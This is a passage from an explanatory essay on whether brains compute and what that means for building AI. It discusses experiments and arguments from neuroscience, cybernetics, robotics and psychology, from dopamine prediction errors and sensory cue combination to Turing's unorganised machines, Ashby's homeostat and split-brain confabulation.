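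It is less clear that LIP does the adding. *A conflict between spatial selection and evidence accumulation in area LIP* explains that the region also highlights places worth looking at, and in these experiments the monkey answers by looking somewhere. In 2016 Leor Katz and colleagues temporarily silenced LIP with a drug, and the monkeys judged the dots about as well as before. So the monkeys seem to add up evidence, but LIP may only receive a copy of the total.

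### Dopamine and errors in predicted reward

The monkeys had to learn that looking at the correct target earned them a reward. One way to learn such things is to predict how much reward is coming and to correct the prediction whenever it is wrong. Computer scientists developed a version of this method for machines, called temporal-difference learning. At each moment the learner calculates an error:

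error = reward received now + reward still expected − reward expected a moment ago

It then adjusts its earlier expectation by a fraction of the error. Suppose an animal has learned that a light always comes before one unit of juice. When the light appears without warning, expected reward jumps from 0 to 1, so the error is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. When the juice arrives, the animal receives 1, expects nothing more and had expected 1, so the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice fails to arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

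In the 1980s and 1990s the neurophysiologist Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from dopamine-releasing neurons in monkeys' midbrains. The neurons fired in a burst when the monkeys received unexpected juice. Once the monkeys had learned that a signal came before the juice, the neurons fired at the signal and no longer responded to the juice. When the juice failed to come, firing fell below its usual rate at about the time the juice was due. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that this pattern closely matched the error in temporal-difference learning.

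This is some of the best evidence for the answer-finding view, because the theorists had not designed the equation to fit these neurons. The dip is especially strong evidence because nothing happens in the outside world when juice fails to arrive, so the neurons can only be responding to a difference between what happened and what the animal expected. Later experiments also suggest that the signal causes learning. When researchers used light to make rats' dopamine neurons fire at the right moment, the rats learned a connection they would otherwise have missed. But some dopamine neurons respond to movement or novelty, so the equation does not fully describe what dopamine does.

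### Combining sight and touch

Ernst and Banks (2002) tested whether people combine sight and touch in the statistically best way. Suppose you judge the height of a ridge by looking at it while holding it between finger and thumb. Each sense gives an estimate that is right on average but varies from one occasion to the next. The variance, or average squared error, measures how unreliable each estimate is. Suppose it is 1 for sight and 4 for touch.

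If the two errors are independent, the best weighted average gives each sense a weight in proportion to 1 divided by its variance. That is 1/1 = 1 for sight and 1/4 = 0.25 for touch. The weights have to add up to 1, so we divide both by 1.25:

- weight on sight = 1 / 1.25 = 0.8
- weight on touch = 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2

To find the variance of the combined estimate, we square each weight and multiply it by that sense's variance:

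- combined variance = (0.8² × 1) + (0.2² × 4) = 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8

If you estimate 56 millimetres by sight and 51 by touch, your best combined estimate is 55. Its variance is lower than that of sight alone, so touch helps even though it is much less reliable. But it helps only if you get the weights about right. A plain average would have a variance of 1.25, which is higher than that of sight alone, so you would do better to ignore touch.

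Four people who did not know the experiment's purpose judged which of two ridges was taller. They saw each virtual ridge in a mirror and felt it through devices that pushed back against the finger and thumb. The ridges averaged 55 millimetres in height, and each appeared for one second. Ernst and Banks first tested each sense alone, and measured how big a difference in height people needed to pick the taller ridge 84% of the time. People needed a difference of about 8.5% of the ridge's height by touch, about 4% by sight when the image was clear, and 20% by sight when the experimenters added a lot of visual noise. From these figures, the formula predicts that the weight on sight will fall from about 0.8 to about 0.15 as the image gets worse.

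Ernst and Banks then let people use both senses at once, but made the ridge they saw up to 6 millimetres taller or shorter than the one they felt. Nobody noticed the difference. When the image was clear, people's judgements stayed close to the height they saw. When it was noisy, their judgements moved towards the height they felt, about as far as the formula predicted. People were also more precise with both senses than with either alone, again by about as much as predicted. The noise changed at random from trial to trial and people got no feedback, so they must have set new weights on each trial within a second.

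The study tested only four people on a simple task. Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005) add that the studies with nearly optimal results used sights and touches that coincided in space. That limit is reasonable, since nobody should average the seen height of one object with the felt height of another. Within it, the result is impressive, because the formula has no adjustable numbers and every prediction comes from the tests of each sense alone.

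The experiment shows that people solve the problem well, but it does not show how. Ernst and Banks note that the brain may not have to calculate any variances. It could instead use one row of neurons for sight and another for touch, in which each neuron responds most strongly to a certain height. A clear image produces a narrow peak of activity in the first row, and a noisy image produces a broad one. If other neurons multiply the two rows together point by point, the result peaks closer to the narrower peak, much as the formula requires. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* argues that researchers often move without justification from the claim that behaviour fits the rules of probability to the claim that the brain works by applying them. That is a good criticism of some theories of the brain, but the formula may still be useful to an AI developer.

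### Does everything compute?

A more basic objection is that saying the brain computes means nothing, because the same can be said of any object. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system runs every program of a certain simple kind. Suppose a rock warms in the sun and passes through four slightly different physical states in four seconds. If we label the first and third states "A" and the second and fourth "B", the rock has gone through A, B, A, B, just as a program that alternates between those two states would. Searle similarly argued that the wall behind his desk contains so many moving molecules that some pattern among them must match the structure of the word processor WordStar. He concluded that something computes only because an observer interprets it that way, not because of its physics.

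The rock's supposed computation comes entirely from labels that somebody attached after watching it, and those labels don't help predict what the rock would have done with a different input. A calculator that turns 2 + 3 into 5 would have turned 2 + 4 into 6, and anyone who knows how it works could have predicted that. Ernst and Banks's formula similarly predicted what people would do when the image got worse. Searle accepted that a stricter definition of computation might exclude the wall, but he still thought that computation depended on an observer.

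The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini answers this with a definition that does not mention observers. In Piccinini's account, a physical system computes if it is a mechanism whose function is to turn inputs into outputs by a rule that depends only on differences within the signals, not on what they are made of. A rock does not compute because it has no function, and a stomach does not because the way it digests bread depends on what bread is made of. The brain looks like a better candidate. Pulses in the optic and auditory nerves are the same kind of event, though light sets off one and sound the other, and what matters is which neurons fire and when. Piccinini thinks that brains compute in their own way, using neither the strings of digits in a laptop nor the smoothly varying quantities in an analogue machine.

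The AI researchers Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap think the argument is mostly about words. According to Brette's *Brains as Computers* (2022), they define a computer as physical machinery that can, in theory, compute any computable function. A thrown ball doesn't meet this definition, since it can only trace one kind of curve. But a person with enough paper, time and patience can follow any program, so by this definition the brain is literally a computer. If "computer" instead means something that works like a laptop, the brain obviously isn't one.

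Brette replies that "can in theory" is too loose a standard. In theory, one can wire a pile of electronic parts to compute any function, but the pile is not a computer until something wires it according to instructions. For Brette, a computer is something programmable, and a cat cannot program itself to play chess. He accepts that an educated person can carry out a list of instructions. He thinks the question worth asking is whether seeing, deciding and moving are also calculations, only unconscious ones.

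That is the right question, and the example of long division does not settle it. But Brette's definition is stricter than the answer-finding view needs, since a simple pocket calculator finds answers by computing even though it is not programmable. The three sets of experiments give some reason to think that parts of the brain also find answers by computing, whether or not the whole brain should be called a computer.

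History also gives a reason for caution. *Evolved biocultural beings (who invented computers)* quotes Searle's remark that Leibniz compared the brain to a mill and Freud compared it to hydraulic systems. The computer may just be the latest machine to impress people, but people have made computers judge motion and learn from rewards, which nobody could make a mill do.

### Neural codes and the games chip

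Neuroscientists often say that a neuron "encodes" something, such as the direction of motion. Brette (2018) argues in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* that this is often misleading, partly because the supposed code depends on details of the experiment that the neuron's firing does not carry. Suppose a neuron fires more when dots move faster and also when they are brighter. An experimenter who keeps the brightness fixed can work out the speed by counting pulses, but the rest of the brain cannot work it out from the count alone, because brightness outside the laboratory keeps changing.

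Brette also points out that a code is useful only to someone who knows what its symbols stand for. The experimenter knows what was on the screen, but the brain has only the pulses, and must somehow learn about the world from how they relate to one another and to the animal's movements. Finally, Brette objects to treating pulses as messages that pass along a line from the eye to a decision. Each pulse affects other neurons, which in turn affect the neuron that fired it, and the animal's movements change what it senses next.

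These are good reasons not to treat a correlation as an explanation, but they are weaker reasons to doubt that brains compute. In *Codes, communication and cognition*, the cognitive scientist Harnad (2019) distinguishes Claude Shannon's theory of information, which is about sending signals faithfully, from Turing's theory of computation, which is about what procedures can do. One can give up the idea of a code that something in the head has to read and still think that the brain produces its abilities by computing. The sight-and-touch experiment, for example, involved no recordings from neurons.

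Jonas and Kording raised a more practical doubt by testing the methods of neuroscience on a system that people already understood completely. They chose the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I. An early Atari games console used a nearly identical version. The chip has 3,510 transistors, and hobbyists had mapped every connection. Jonas and Kording simulated it starting up three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and studied it as if it were a brain.

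The researchers began by removing one transistor at a time, much as neurologists learn from patients with brain damage. Removing the transistor made no difference in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. The other 385 transistors were necessary for some games but not for others. No transistor in the chip is specific to *Donkey Kong*. The transistors do small jobs such as adding, which may matter when one game starts up and not when another does. A neuroscientist who found neurons like these might mistakenly announce the discovery of a *Donkey Kong* cell.

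Recording the transistors' activity did not help much more. A few transistors switched on at rates that strongly tracked the brightness of the last dot on the screen, though none of them had anything directly to do with brightness. Averaging the activity of whole regions produced rhythms much like brain waves, but these rhythms were by-products of the chip's operation. A statistical method that used all the transistors at once did identify the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. But none of the methods produced anything close to the explanation of the chip that engineering students learn.

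The study is a good reason to be careful with the LIP recordings, since a neuron can track a quantity without doing anything important with it. The dots experiments are somewhat more convincing than the search for *Donkey Kong* cells, because researchers had a model of the task that predicted how firing should change with the strength of the motion. The study is not evidence against the answer-finding view, though. The methods failed to show how the chip computes even though it is a computer, so a similar failure with a brain would be poor evidence that the brain doesn't compute. Jonas and Kording accept that brains differ from chips in many ways, but most of the differences they list, such as the hundreds of types of neuron, should make brains harder to understand.

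### How much a builder has to find

Even if the brain finds answers by computing, AI could be very hard or fairly easy to build. The difficulty depends a lot on how many procedures the brain uses and where they come from.

If the brain uses a different procedure for each of thousands of abilities, such as judging motion, recognising faces and using grammar, then a builder has to find each procedure or a substitute for it. Success with motion would be little help with grammar. A machine might do very well at the tasks researchers had worked out and fail completely at the rest, and finding the remaining procedures might take many decades.

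If the brain instead has a few general learning rules and learns the rest from experience, a builder has far less to find. The rule for correcting predictions of reward fits on one line. So does the rule that the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949, that if one cell repeatedly helps to make another fire, the connection between them gets stronger (Shankar, Pan and colleagues, 2025). A builder who had the right rules could leave motion, faces and grammar to training. But as with Ashby's genes, the rules might take a long time to find, and they might work only in a network that already has the right structure.

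The experiments do not settle which picture is right. Monkeys seem to add up evidence from different kinds of stimuli, which suggests a shared procedure, but this evidence comes from only two kinds of task. Ernst and Banks's volunteers combined their senses well without any feedback, so they already had the skill before the experiment. They might have been born with it or learned it from decades of picking things up.

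The two pictures are also compatible, since a few learning rules could give an adult brain thousands of special procedures. So the complexity of the adult brain is not good evidence that AI has to be hard to build. *Is coding a relevant metaphor for building AI?* (2019), a response to Brette by the AI researcher Adam Santoro and colleagues, argues that experience in AI supports learning rules over the study of codes. They write that the richest theoretical insights came from studying "control, optimization, and learning processes".

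Jonas and Kording remark that if the brain is simple, people may be able to discover how it works by guessing and testing, but that if it isn't, this approach might never succeed. The same applies to building AI, where guessing and testing is a reasonable way to look for a one-line learning rule but hopeless for finding ten thousand separate procedures.

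## The view that brain activity has no built-in aim

A brain may also acquire its procedures by guessing and testing. A young baby waves its arms long before it can reach for a toy. According to the no-aim view, the baby's brain activity is similarly undirected at first, and useful behaviour develops only as pain and teaching eliminate the rest.

People who say that brain activity has no aim can mean three things. They may mean that nobody designed the brain for a purpose, which is true if it evolved. They may mean that nothing in the brain steers behaviour towards a particular result. Or they may mean that the brain isn't answering a question, so it is a mistake to look for the problem that its activity solves. A pocket calculator answers questions but doesn't steer towards anything. A thermostat steers a room towards 20 degrees, but it is debatable whether it answers a question. Both have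 designers. So evidence for one of these claims may not support the others, and only the claim about questions directly contradicts the answer-finding view.

### Turing's unorganised machines

In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing accepted that some parts of the brain are circuits with definite jobs, such as breathing and sneezing. But he thought that much of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has no definite job at birth. Its activity is uncoordinated and has little effect in a baby, but by adulthood it has large effects that serve purposes, which depend on the person's upbringing. Turing concluded that the infant cortex is an "unorganised machine" that training can organise.

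His example of such a machine is small enough to work through by hand. It has five units, each of which is always at either 0 or 1. Each unit takes its input from two units picked at random, one of which may be itself:

- unit 1 from units 2 and 3
- unit 2 from units 3 and 5
- unit 3 from units 4 and 5
- unit 4 from units 3 and 4
- unit 5 from units 2 and 5

At each tick of a clock, every unit becomes 1 minus the product of its two inputs. In other words, it becomes 0 if both inputs were 1 a moment ago, and 1 otherwise. Suppose the units start at 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. Unit 1's inputs are 1 and 0, whose product is 0, so it stays at 1. Unit 5's inputs are both 1, so it becomes 0. The same sum for every unit gives this history:

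| Moment | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The network is in the same state at moment 6 as at moment 4, so it will alternate between two states forever. From 24 of the 32 possible starting states, it enters a different cycle, in which all five units switch on and off together. Neither cycle is a mistake, because there was no correct result for it to reach. The network has only 32 states and each one determines the next, so it had to end up repeating itself.

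The units can do useful work. Each follows the rule "not both", and an engineer with enough of them can build any circuit in ordinary logic. But the network lacks a useful pattern of connections. Turing therefore described larger networks with a small switch in each connection, so that a trainer could let some signals through and block others. He thought that a trainer with enough units and time could make such a network do any required job.

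### Training by pleasure and pain

Setting switches one at a time is not much like teaching. Turing noted that parents rely largely on rewards and punishments, so he also described a machine that a teacher could train with only two signals, which he called pleasure and pain. The machine starts with a mostly blank table of instructions. When it reaches a situation that the table doesn't cover, it fills in a provisional entry at random and acts on it. A pain signal erases all the provisional entries, and a pleasure signal makes them permanent.

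Suppose such a machine has to learn to press the left button when a light is red and the right button when it is green. The light turns red and the machine happens to choose left, which is correct, but the teacher gives no signal. Then the light turns green and it chooses left again. The teacher gives pain, which erases both entries, including the correct one. The teacher should have given pleasure after the first choice.

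The timing of the signals matters a lot when there is more to learn. Suppose a machine has to learn which of two choices is right in each of ten situations. If it receives a pleasure signal only after a perfect run through all ten, it will need about a thousand runs on average. If it receives one after every right choice, it will need about twenty choices.

Turing tried this on paper and managed to train one of these machines to be a universal machine with the help of some external memory, but he found his method a little disappointing. He gave the machine a constant pain signal for thousands of moments, so that none of its random choices became permanent, and studied its behaviour until he could tell which internal situation it was in. He needed this knowledge to decide when to reward the machine, and no child's teacher knows a pupil in that much detail.

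The brain seems to have a better signal. The dopamine neurons in Schultz's monkeys responded as soon as a light signaled that juice was more likely, well before the juice came, so they could mark an early step as good. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that all brain activity is aimless until a teacher intervenes, because the brain's own reward system does some of the teaching.

### A machine that trained itself

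Ashby's homeostat had no teacher. It tried random settings until its four needles settled at the centre. Each needle moved with a magnet, and the further the magnet swung, the more current its unit sent to push the other magnets. A switch with 25 positions determined how strongly a current pushed and in which direction. Ashby had copied the switch's values from a published table of random numbers. If a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, its switch began to step to a new position every two or three seconds.

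In one test, Ashby connected a single unit to itself and reversed the connection by hand, so that each correction made the error worse. The magnet swung away, the switch stepped once, and its new position happened to bring the magnet back. When he reversed the connection again, the first three new positions failed and the fourth worked.

Ashby compared this with an aeroplane's automatic pilot. If a mechanic connects an ordinary one to the wing flaps the wrong way round, it will respond to a small roll by rolling the plane further, and will keep doing so. An automatic pilot built like the homeostat would respond wrongly at first, then change its own connections until the plane flew level, provided the plane had enough height.

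The homeostat's changes were random, but Ashby chose the limit that triggered them, which was the angle at which its switches began to move. He thought that pain does a similar job in animals, and cited a seven-year-old girl who could not feel it. As a baby she had crawled over rocks until her hands and knees were torn, and her mother several times smelt burning and found her leaning against the hot stove. Evolution gave most people a limit that she lacked. So even on Ashby's account, a brain needs some built-in way to tell that things are going badly, but not a built-in idea of how to put them right.

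### Competence without comprehension

Ashby used the example of an engine driver who sees a red signal and closes the throttle. The train's safety depends on the driver's neurons, none of which understands what a train or a signal is. No single neuron's activity can be correct by itself, because the arm movement that closes the throttle from one side of the cab opens it from the other.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this competence without comprehension. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest, which leaves it all the food. That is the reason for the behavior, but the chick doesn't know it, and neither did anyone else until biologists worked it out. Dennett thought that Darwin and Turing had made the same discovery. Darwin showed that a process with no understanding can produce well-designed animals, and Turing showed that for a perfect computing machine "it is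 not requisite to know what arithmetic is". In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), Dennett argues that comprehension is itself built from many small competences that involve no comprehension.

Dennett's idea of competence without comprehension is a good answer to anyone who thinks that only a mind could make a mind. But it is no evidence against the answer-finding view, because the standard example of such competence is a calculator, and calculators find answers. Dennett also thought that brains compute. Showing that brains don't find answers would require an example of a system that behaves cleverly without computing anything.

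### The steam-engine governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder used the example of a steam engine in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995). Eighteenth-century mill owners needed steam engines that ran at a steady speed, but the speed changed whenever the steam pressure or the load did. One conceivable solution, which Murphy (2015) quotes from van Gelder, is a program that measures the engine's speed and compares it with the desired speed. If the two differ, the program measures the steam pressure, calculates how much the pressure should change, works out how far to move the valve, moves it, and starts again.

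James Watt's governor does the job with a spindle that turns with the engine and has two hinged arms, each with a weight on the end. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage closes the steam valve. When it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens. At a steady speed the arms settle at an angle from the vertical given by

cos(angle) = *g* / (*l* × *s*²)

where *g* is the strength of gravity (9.8), *l* is the length of the arms in metres, and *s* is the speed of the spindle in radians per second. If the arms are half a metre long and the spindle turns 50 times a minute, they settle at about 44 degrees. At 60 turns a minute they rise to about 60 degrees. Nothing in the governor calculates this. There is no moment at which it has measured the speed but not yet decided what to do, because the speed, the arms and the valve all affect one another all the time. Van Gelder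 concluded that the governor does not compute, and suggested that thinking may be more like this than like running a program.

The governor is a better example than Topper's soap bubble because it does a job that somebody wanted done. An obvious reply is that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed, which is why Watt put them there. Van Gelder answered that the arms lag behind when the speed changes, and that their relation to the engine is too subtle to count as one thing standing for another. The psychologist François Tonneau suggests that the two sides probably mean different things by "representation". That seems right, so arguing about the word won't settle how brains work.

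Ashby would also have disagreed with van Gelder, at least in wording. In 1970 Conant and Ashby published *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, which offers a proof of the claim in its title. They hoped neuroscientists would learn from it what a brain has to do to keep its owner alive. But they used "model" in a weak sense. Roughly, the simplest of the best possible regulators always responds in the same way to the same state of the system, so its actions correspond to those states. A governor can be a model in this sense without containing anything like a map or a theory of steam engines.

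A more serious problem for van Gelder is that the governor deals with only one quantity, which is always present and acting on it. Someone planning next summer's holiday has to consider trains that haven't left yet and weather that may never happen. The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio call such problems "representation-hungry", because nothing in the surroundings can guide the brain to the right response. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *Theories of structure versus theories of change*, argues that a full account of thinking will need both kinds of explanation, and that the interesting question is how structures that process information can emerge in a constantly changing system. On that account, the governor may be a poor model of how people do their taxes, even if it is a good model of how they keep their balance.

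### Robots without a central model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks tested how much a robot could do without such structures. Most robots in the 1980s were very slow. They used their sensors to build a detailed internal model of the room, planned a route through it, and then moved. Brooks's slogan was "the world is its own best model", and his group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built robots from simple layers that each connected sensors directly to motors. One layer turned the robot away from obstacles, another made it wander, and neither needed a map.

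One of these robots, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from people's offices. The part that looked for cans drove the robot until it stood in front of one, but sent no message to the arm. The arm's controller only checked whether the wheels were turning. When they stopped, the arm reached out, and when something passed between the fingers, the hand closed. To a visitor, Herbert seemed to want the can and have a plan for getting it, but no part of the robot contained such a plan.

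Herbert shows that behaviour can look more purposeful than the machinery behind it, which is a good reason to be careful about attributing goals to brains. But Herbert could do very little, so it doesn't show that brains have no goals. The approach behind Herbert worked well for robot vacuum cleaners but did not lead to anything like general intelligence. Brooks wrote in 2018 that the research communities he had helped to found, on artificial life and on simulating animal behaviour, had not met their early goals, and that nobody had evolved a system with the rudiments of a complete intelligence, even that of a very simple creature.

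### Do people have stable goals?

If a person's brain steered towards one fixed goal, their choices should fit a single ranking of outcomes from worst to best. Often they don't. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered students pairs of bets like these:

- a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1
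- a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2

Both bets are worth just under $4 on average. Many students picked the safe bet when they had to choose, but asked for more money to sell the risky one. Almost three quarters of the 173 students set a higher price on the risky bet every time they had picked the safe one.

No single ranking fits that pattern, and it could be expensive. Suppose someone owns the risky bet, prefers the safe one, and values the safe bet at $3.50 and the risky one at $5. A dealer could swap the safe bet for the risky one, buy the safe bet for $3.50, and sell the risky bet back for $5. The customer would own the same bet as before and be $1.50 poorer. (This assumes that their prices are the same for buying and selling.)

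The experiment is good evidence against one fixed ranking that covers everything, but weak evidence against goals in general. All the students presumably wanted more money, and they were inconsistent only about two bets of nearly equal value. A chess program that sometimes picks the worse of two similar moves still plays to win. Researchers now look for incoherence like the students' in AI models.

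People also do things that are hard to explain without a lasting goal. Andrew Wiles came across Fermat's Last Theorem in a library when he was ten and wanted to prove it, and he kept that aim as his surroundings changed. More than twenty years later, he spent seven years working on it, mostly in secret. When another mathematician found a gap in the proof, Wiles spent a further year repairing it.

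Much of what keeps people to their plans is outside their heads, such as mortgages, diaries, colleagues and wedding vows. A defender of the view that brain activity has no built-in aim can point to this. But Andrew Wiles had told few people that he was trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, so hardly anyone was holding him to it.

### Purpose as feedback

The best-known defence of built-in purpose came out of a wartime weapons project. The historian Andrew Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow spent part of the Second World War on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device didn't work well enough, but the project led Wiener to think of purpose as reducing the gap between the current state of things and a target.

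Wiener and Bigelow turned this into a definition with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) defines behaviour as purposeful if one can interpret it as directed towards a final condition in which the behaving object stands in a definite relation to something else. A clock doesn't qualify because, although somebody designed it for a purpose, its hands aren't moving towards a final condition. A gun doesn't qualify either, since one can fire it at random. A torpedo that homes in on its target does qualify, and the paper describes its purpose as intrinsic.

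The torpedo is different because it uses negative feedback, meaning that signals from the target correct its course whenever it strays. Feedback can also overcorrect. A machine that follows a light can overshoot, turn back too hard, overshoot further on the other side, and swing more and more widely until it misses. Rosenblueth and his co-authors noticed that people with damage to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, do the same thing when they lift a glass of water. The hand swings more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum controls feedback in purposeful movement.

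This comparison is persuasive because the patient's mistake makes sense only as a failure to reach something. It is good evidence that brains have internal goals, at least for movements that last a second or two. The authors also extend the idea to prediction. A cat runs towards where the mouse will be, and someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both the stone and the target. They suggest that people may differ from other mammals partly in how many such predictions they can combine, which might explain how people can have goals that are decades away.

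This definition is broad enough to give the governor and the homeostat purposes too, and the authors admit that it is fairly vague. But it does show that something can be entirely mechanical and still have a goal. Part of the aimless view survives, because feedback doesn't explain where a goal comes from. Engineers chose the torpedo's target, natural selection presumably produced thirst, and the goal of proving Fermat's Last Theorem came from a library book. So adult brains do seem to have internal goals, but many of the goals people care about most may not have been there from the beginning.

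### How much a builder could leave to chance

The view that brain activity has no built-in aim can make AI look easy. If random changes and some training turned a baby's cortex into an adult's, then builders could make AI by training a random network, without needing to understand intelligence.

Ashby did more than anyone to show the problem with the simple version of this idea, which is that random search takes far too long when one setting must suit many environments. Suppose a random setting of a homeostat has a one in ten chance of suiting any given environment, and the machine takes a second on average to find one that does. Finding a single setting that suits three environments would take under two minutes, but finding one that suits twenty would take 3.2 billion centuries. In *Ashby’s mobile homeostat*, Battle simulated a robot with a homeostat for a brain and found that adding units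 also makes adaptation slower.

Ashby's remedy, as with other large searches, was to let the parts succeed separately. His example is someone watching number plates who wants to see the final digits 0 to 9 in order. About ten billion cars must pass if ten in a row have to show them, but only about a hundred if the watcher can wait for a 0, then a 1, and so on.

So blind variation is enough only if partial success is useful and later changes don't undo it. The homeostat met neither condition. It was either adapted or not, and adapting to a new environment made it lose its adaptation to the old one, whereas a child who learns two times three doesn't forget two times two. Ashby concluded that a large brain must be made of parts that are partly independent of one another.

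Training for today's neural networks avoids the long wait in another way. It calculates whether a small increase in each adjustable number would make the network's errors larger or smaller, then moves the number in the better direction, rather than trying changes blindly. People had to invent this method and networks it works on. So builders may not need a theory of chess or grammar, but they do need to know a good deal about how to make small improvements show up and last.

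### Whether there is anything to copy

The same view can also make AI look hard. If the brain contains no program for solving problems, nobody can find one and copy it into a computer. Perhaps intelligence depends on having a body and growing up among other people, and isn't in the brain at all.

This view has some merit. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved to death in the Australian interior, in a place where the Yandruwandha people lived well. They ate nardoo, the same local fern the Yandruwandha ate, but had not learned the Yandruwandha method of preparing it, which probably makes it safe to live on. Their brains were sound, but they lacked knowledge that many generations had built up, and they couldn't work it out for themselves in time. Turing had made a similar point in 1948. He thought that an isolated person develops no intellectual power, and that the human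 community as a whole carries out the search for new techniques.

But what a brain learns from culture also depends on the brain itself, and a chimpanzee's brain learns less than a human's. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in a young chimpanzee called Gua and raised her for nine months alongside their baby son, Donald, treating them both the same way. Gua did better than Donald at some things at first, but she never learned to say a word. Speech is a slightly unfair test, since chimpanzees have poor control over their voices, but chimpanzees taught to sign have not learned anything close to a child's language either.

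Even if the brain runs no program, a builder could still copy the way it learns or the structure it starts with. If much of human ability comes from culture, that may help builders, because so much of culture is in writing and a machine can train on it. The body is more of a problem. Turing considered building a robot and letting it roam the countryside to learn for itself, but remarked that it "would still have no contact with food, sex, sport" and much else that interests people. If the body matters as much as Brooks thought, machines that learn mainly from text should be noticeably worse at what people learn by handling things than at what people learn by reading.

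## The view that reasoning justifies choices already made

Much of the text a machine could learn from consists of people explaining why they did things. On the view that reasoning justifies choices already made, many of these explanations are sincere but wrong.

This view has a modest version, that people often misreport their reasons, and a bolder one, that the main job of reasoning is to justify choices and persuade other people, not to find good answers. The modest version could be true without the bold one. For example, a mechanic might reason her way to the fault in an engine and later give a mistaken account of how she did it.

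### Split-brain patients

Some striking evidence that people misreport their reasons comes from patients with severe epilepsy. To control their seizures, surgeons cut the corpus callosum, a bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. In most people the left half controls speech. Each half controls the hand on the opposite side of the body and receives what the eyes see on the opposite side of centre. An experimenter can therefore show a picture to only one half of a divided brain by flashing it to one side.

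The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga and colleagues showed the left half of one patient's brain a chicken claw and the right half a snow scene, then asked him to point to cards that went with what he had seen. His right hand picked a chicken and his left hand picked a shovel. The talking half of his brain had not seen the snow, so he should have been unable to explain why he picked the shovel. But *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* reports that when the experimenter asked, he answered "Oh, that's simple" and said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken coop.

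A history of consciousness research, *A little history goes a long way*, describes a patient who could read with both halves of his brain but speak only with the left. When the right half received the words "stand up", he stood up. The experimenter asked why, and the patient said he had needed to stretch.

Researchers have since disputed how completely the operation divides a brain. De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), who disagree with one another about this, report in their joint review *Split-Brain* that patients can say whether and where something appeared anywhere in view. So patients who said they saw "nothing" on the left may have meant that they couldn't tell what it was. Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023) argue in *Visual integration across fixation* that conscious processes stay unified after the operation.

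The newest evidence favours the older picture. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025), which Gazzaniga co-authored, reports on three new patients whose surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum. All three showed the classic signs of a divided brain. One woman insisted that she felt nothing when an object was in her left hand. Yet when the experimenters touched the fingers of that hand, she found the right spot with its thumb all 26 times. When she failed to arrange some coloured blocks with her right hand, she said something was wrong with her vision, but she then completed most of the patterns quickly with her left. She tried only two patterns with her right hand, and the researchers call the observation anecdotal.

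Much of this dispute is about whether a divided brain contains two minds, but the evidence for confabulation doesn't depend on the answer. Even if a little information about the snow reached the half of the brain that talks, the story about the chicken coop was still wrong. A bigger limitation is that there are very few such patients, and the experimenters deliberately kept the relevant facts from that half. In a healthy brain, those facts would normally reach it.

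### Stockings and detergent

Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Verbal Reports on Mental Processes* (1977) that healthy people also give false accounts of their reasons. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned its position. When the interviewer asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it, "usually with a worried glance at the interviewer".

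In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later answered simple questions. Pairs such as "ocean-moon" made them more likely to say Tide when asked to name a detergent. On average, such pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but hardly ever gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

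Nisbett and Wilson also retold a 1931 experiment that is more relevant to AI developers because people had to solve a problem. The psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. One solution is to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving as he walked past. They typically found the solution within 45 seconds, but fewer than a third mentioned the hint. Maier also gave some people a useless hint first, which was to twirl a weight on a cord. They all credited the useless hint and denied that the moving cord had helped.

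Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people don't observe the causes of their own choices, but work out what would plausibly make somebody choose that way, just as a stranger might. A study of 152 students supports this. Some read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* that included a description of a baby's messy crib, and others read the extract without it. The description made no detectable difference to how moving they found the extract, but 86% of those who had read it said that it had made the extract more moving. The students who hadn't read the description predicted almost exactly the same thing.

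These results don't show how often people are wrong in ordinary life, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They acknowledge this, and add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than their subjects' reports.

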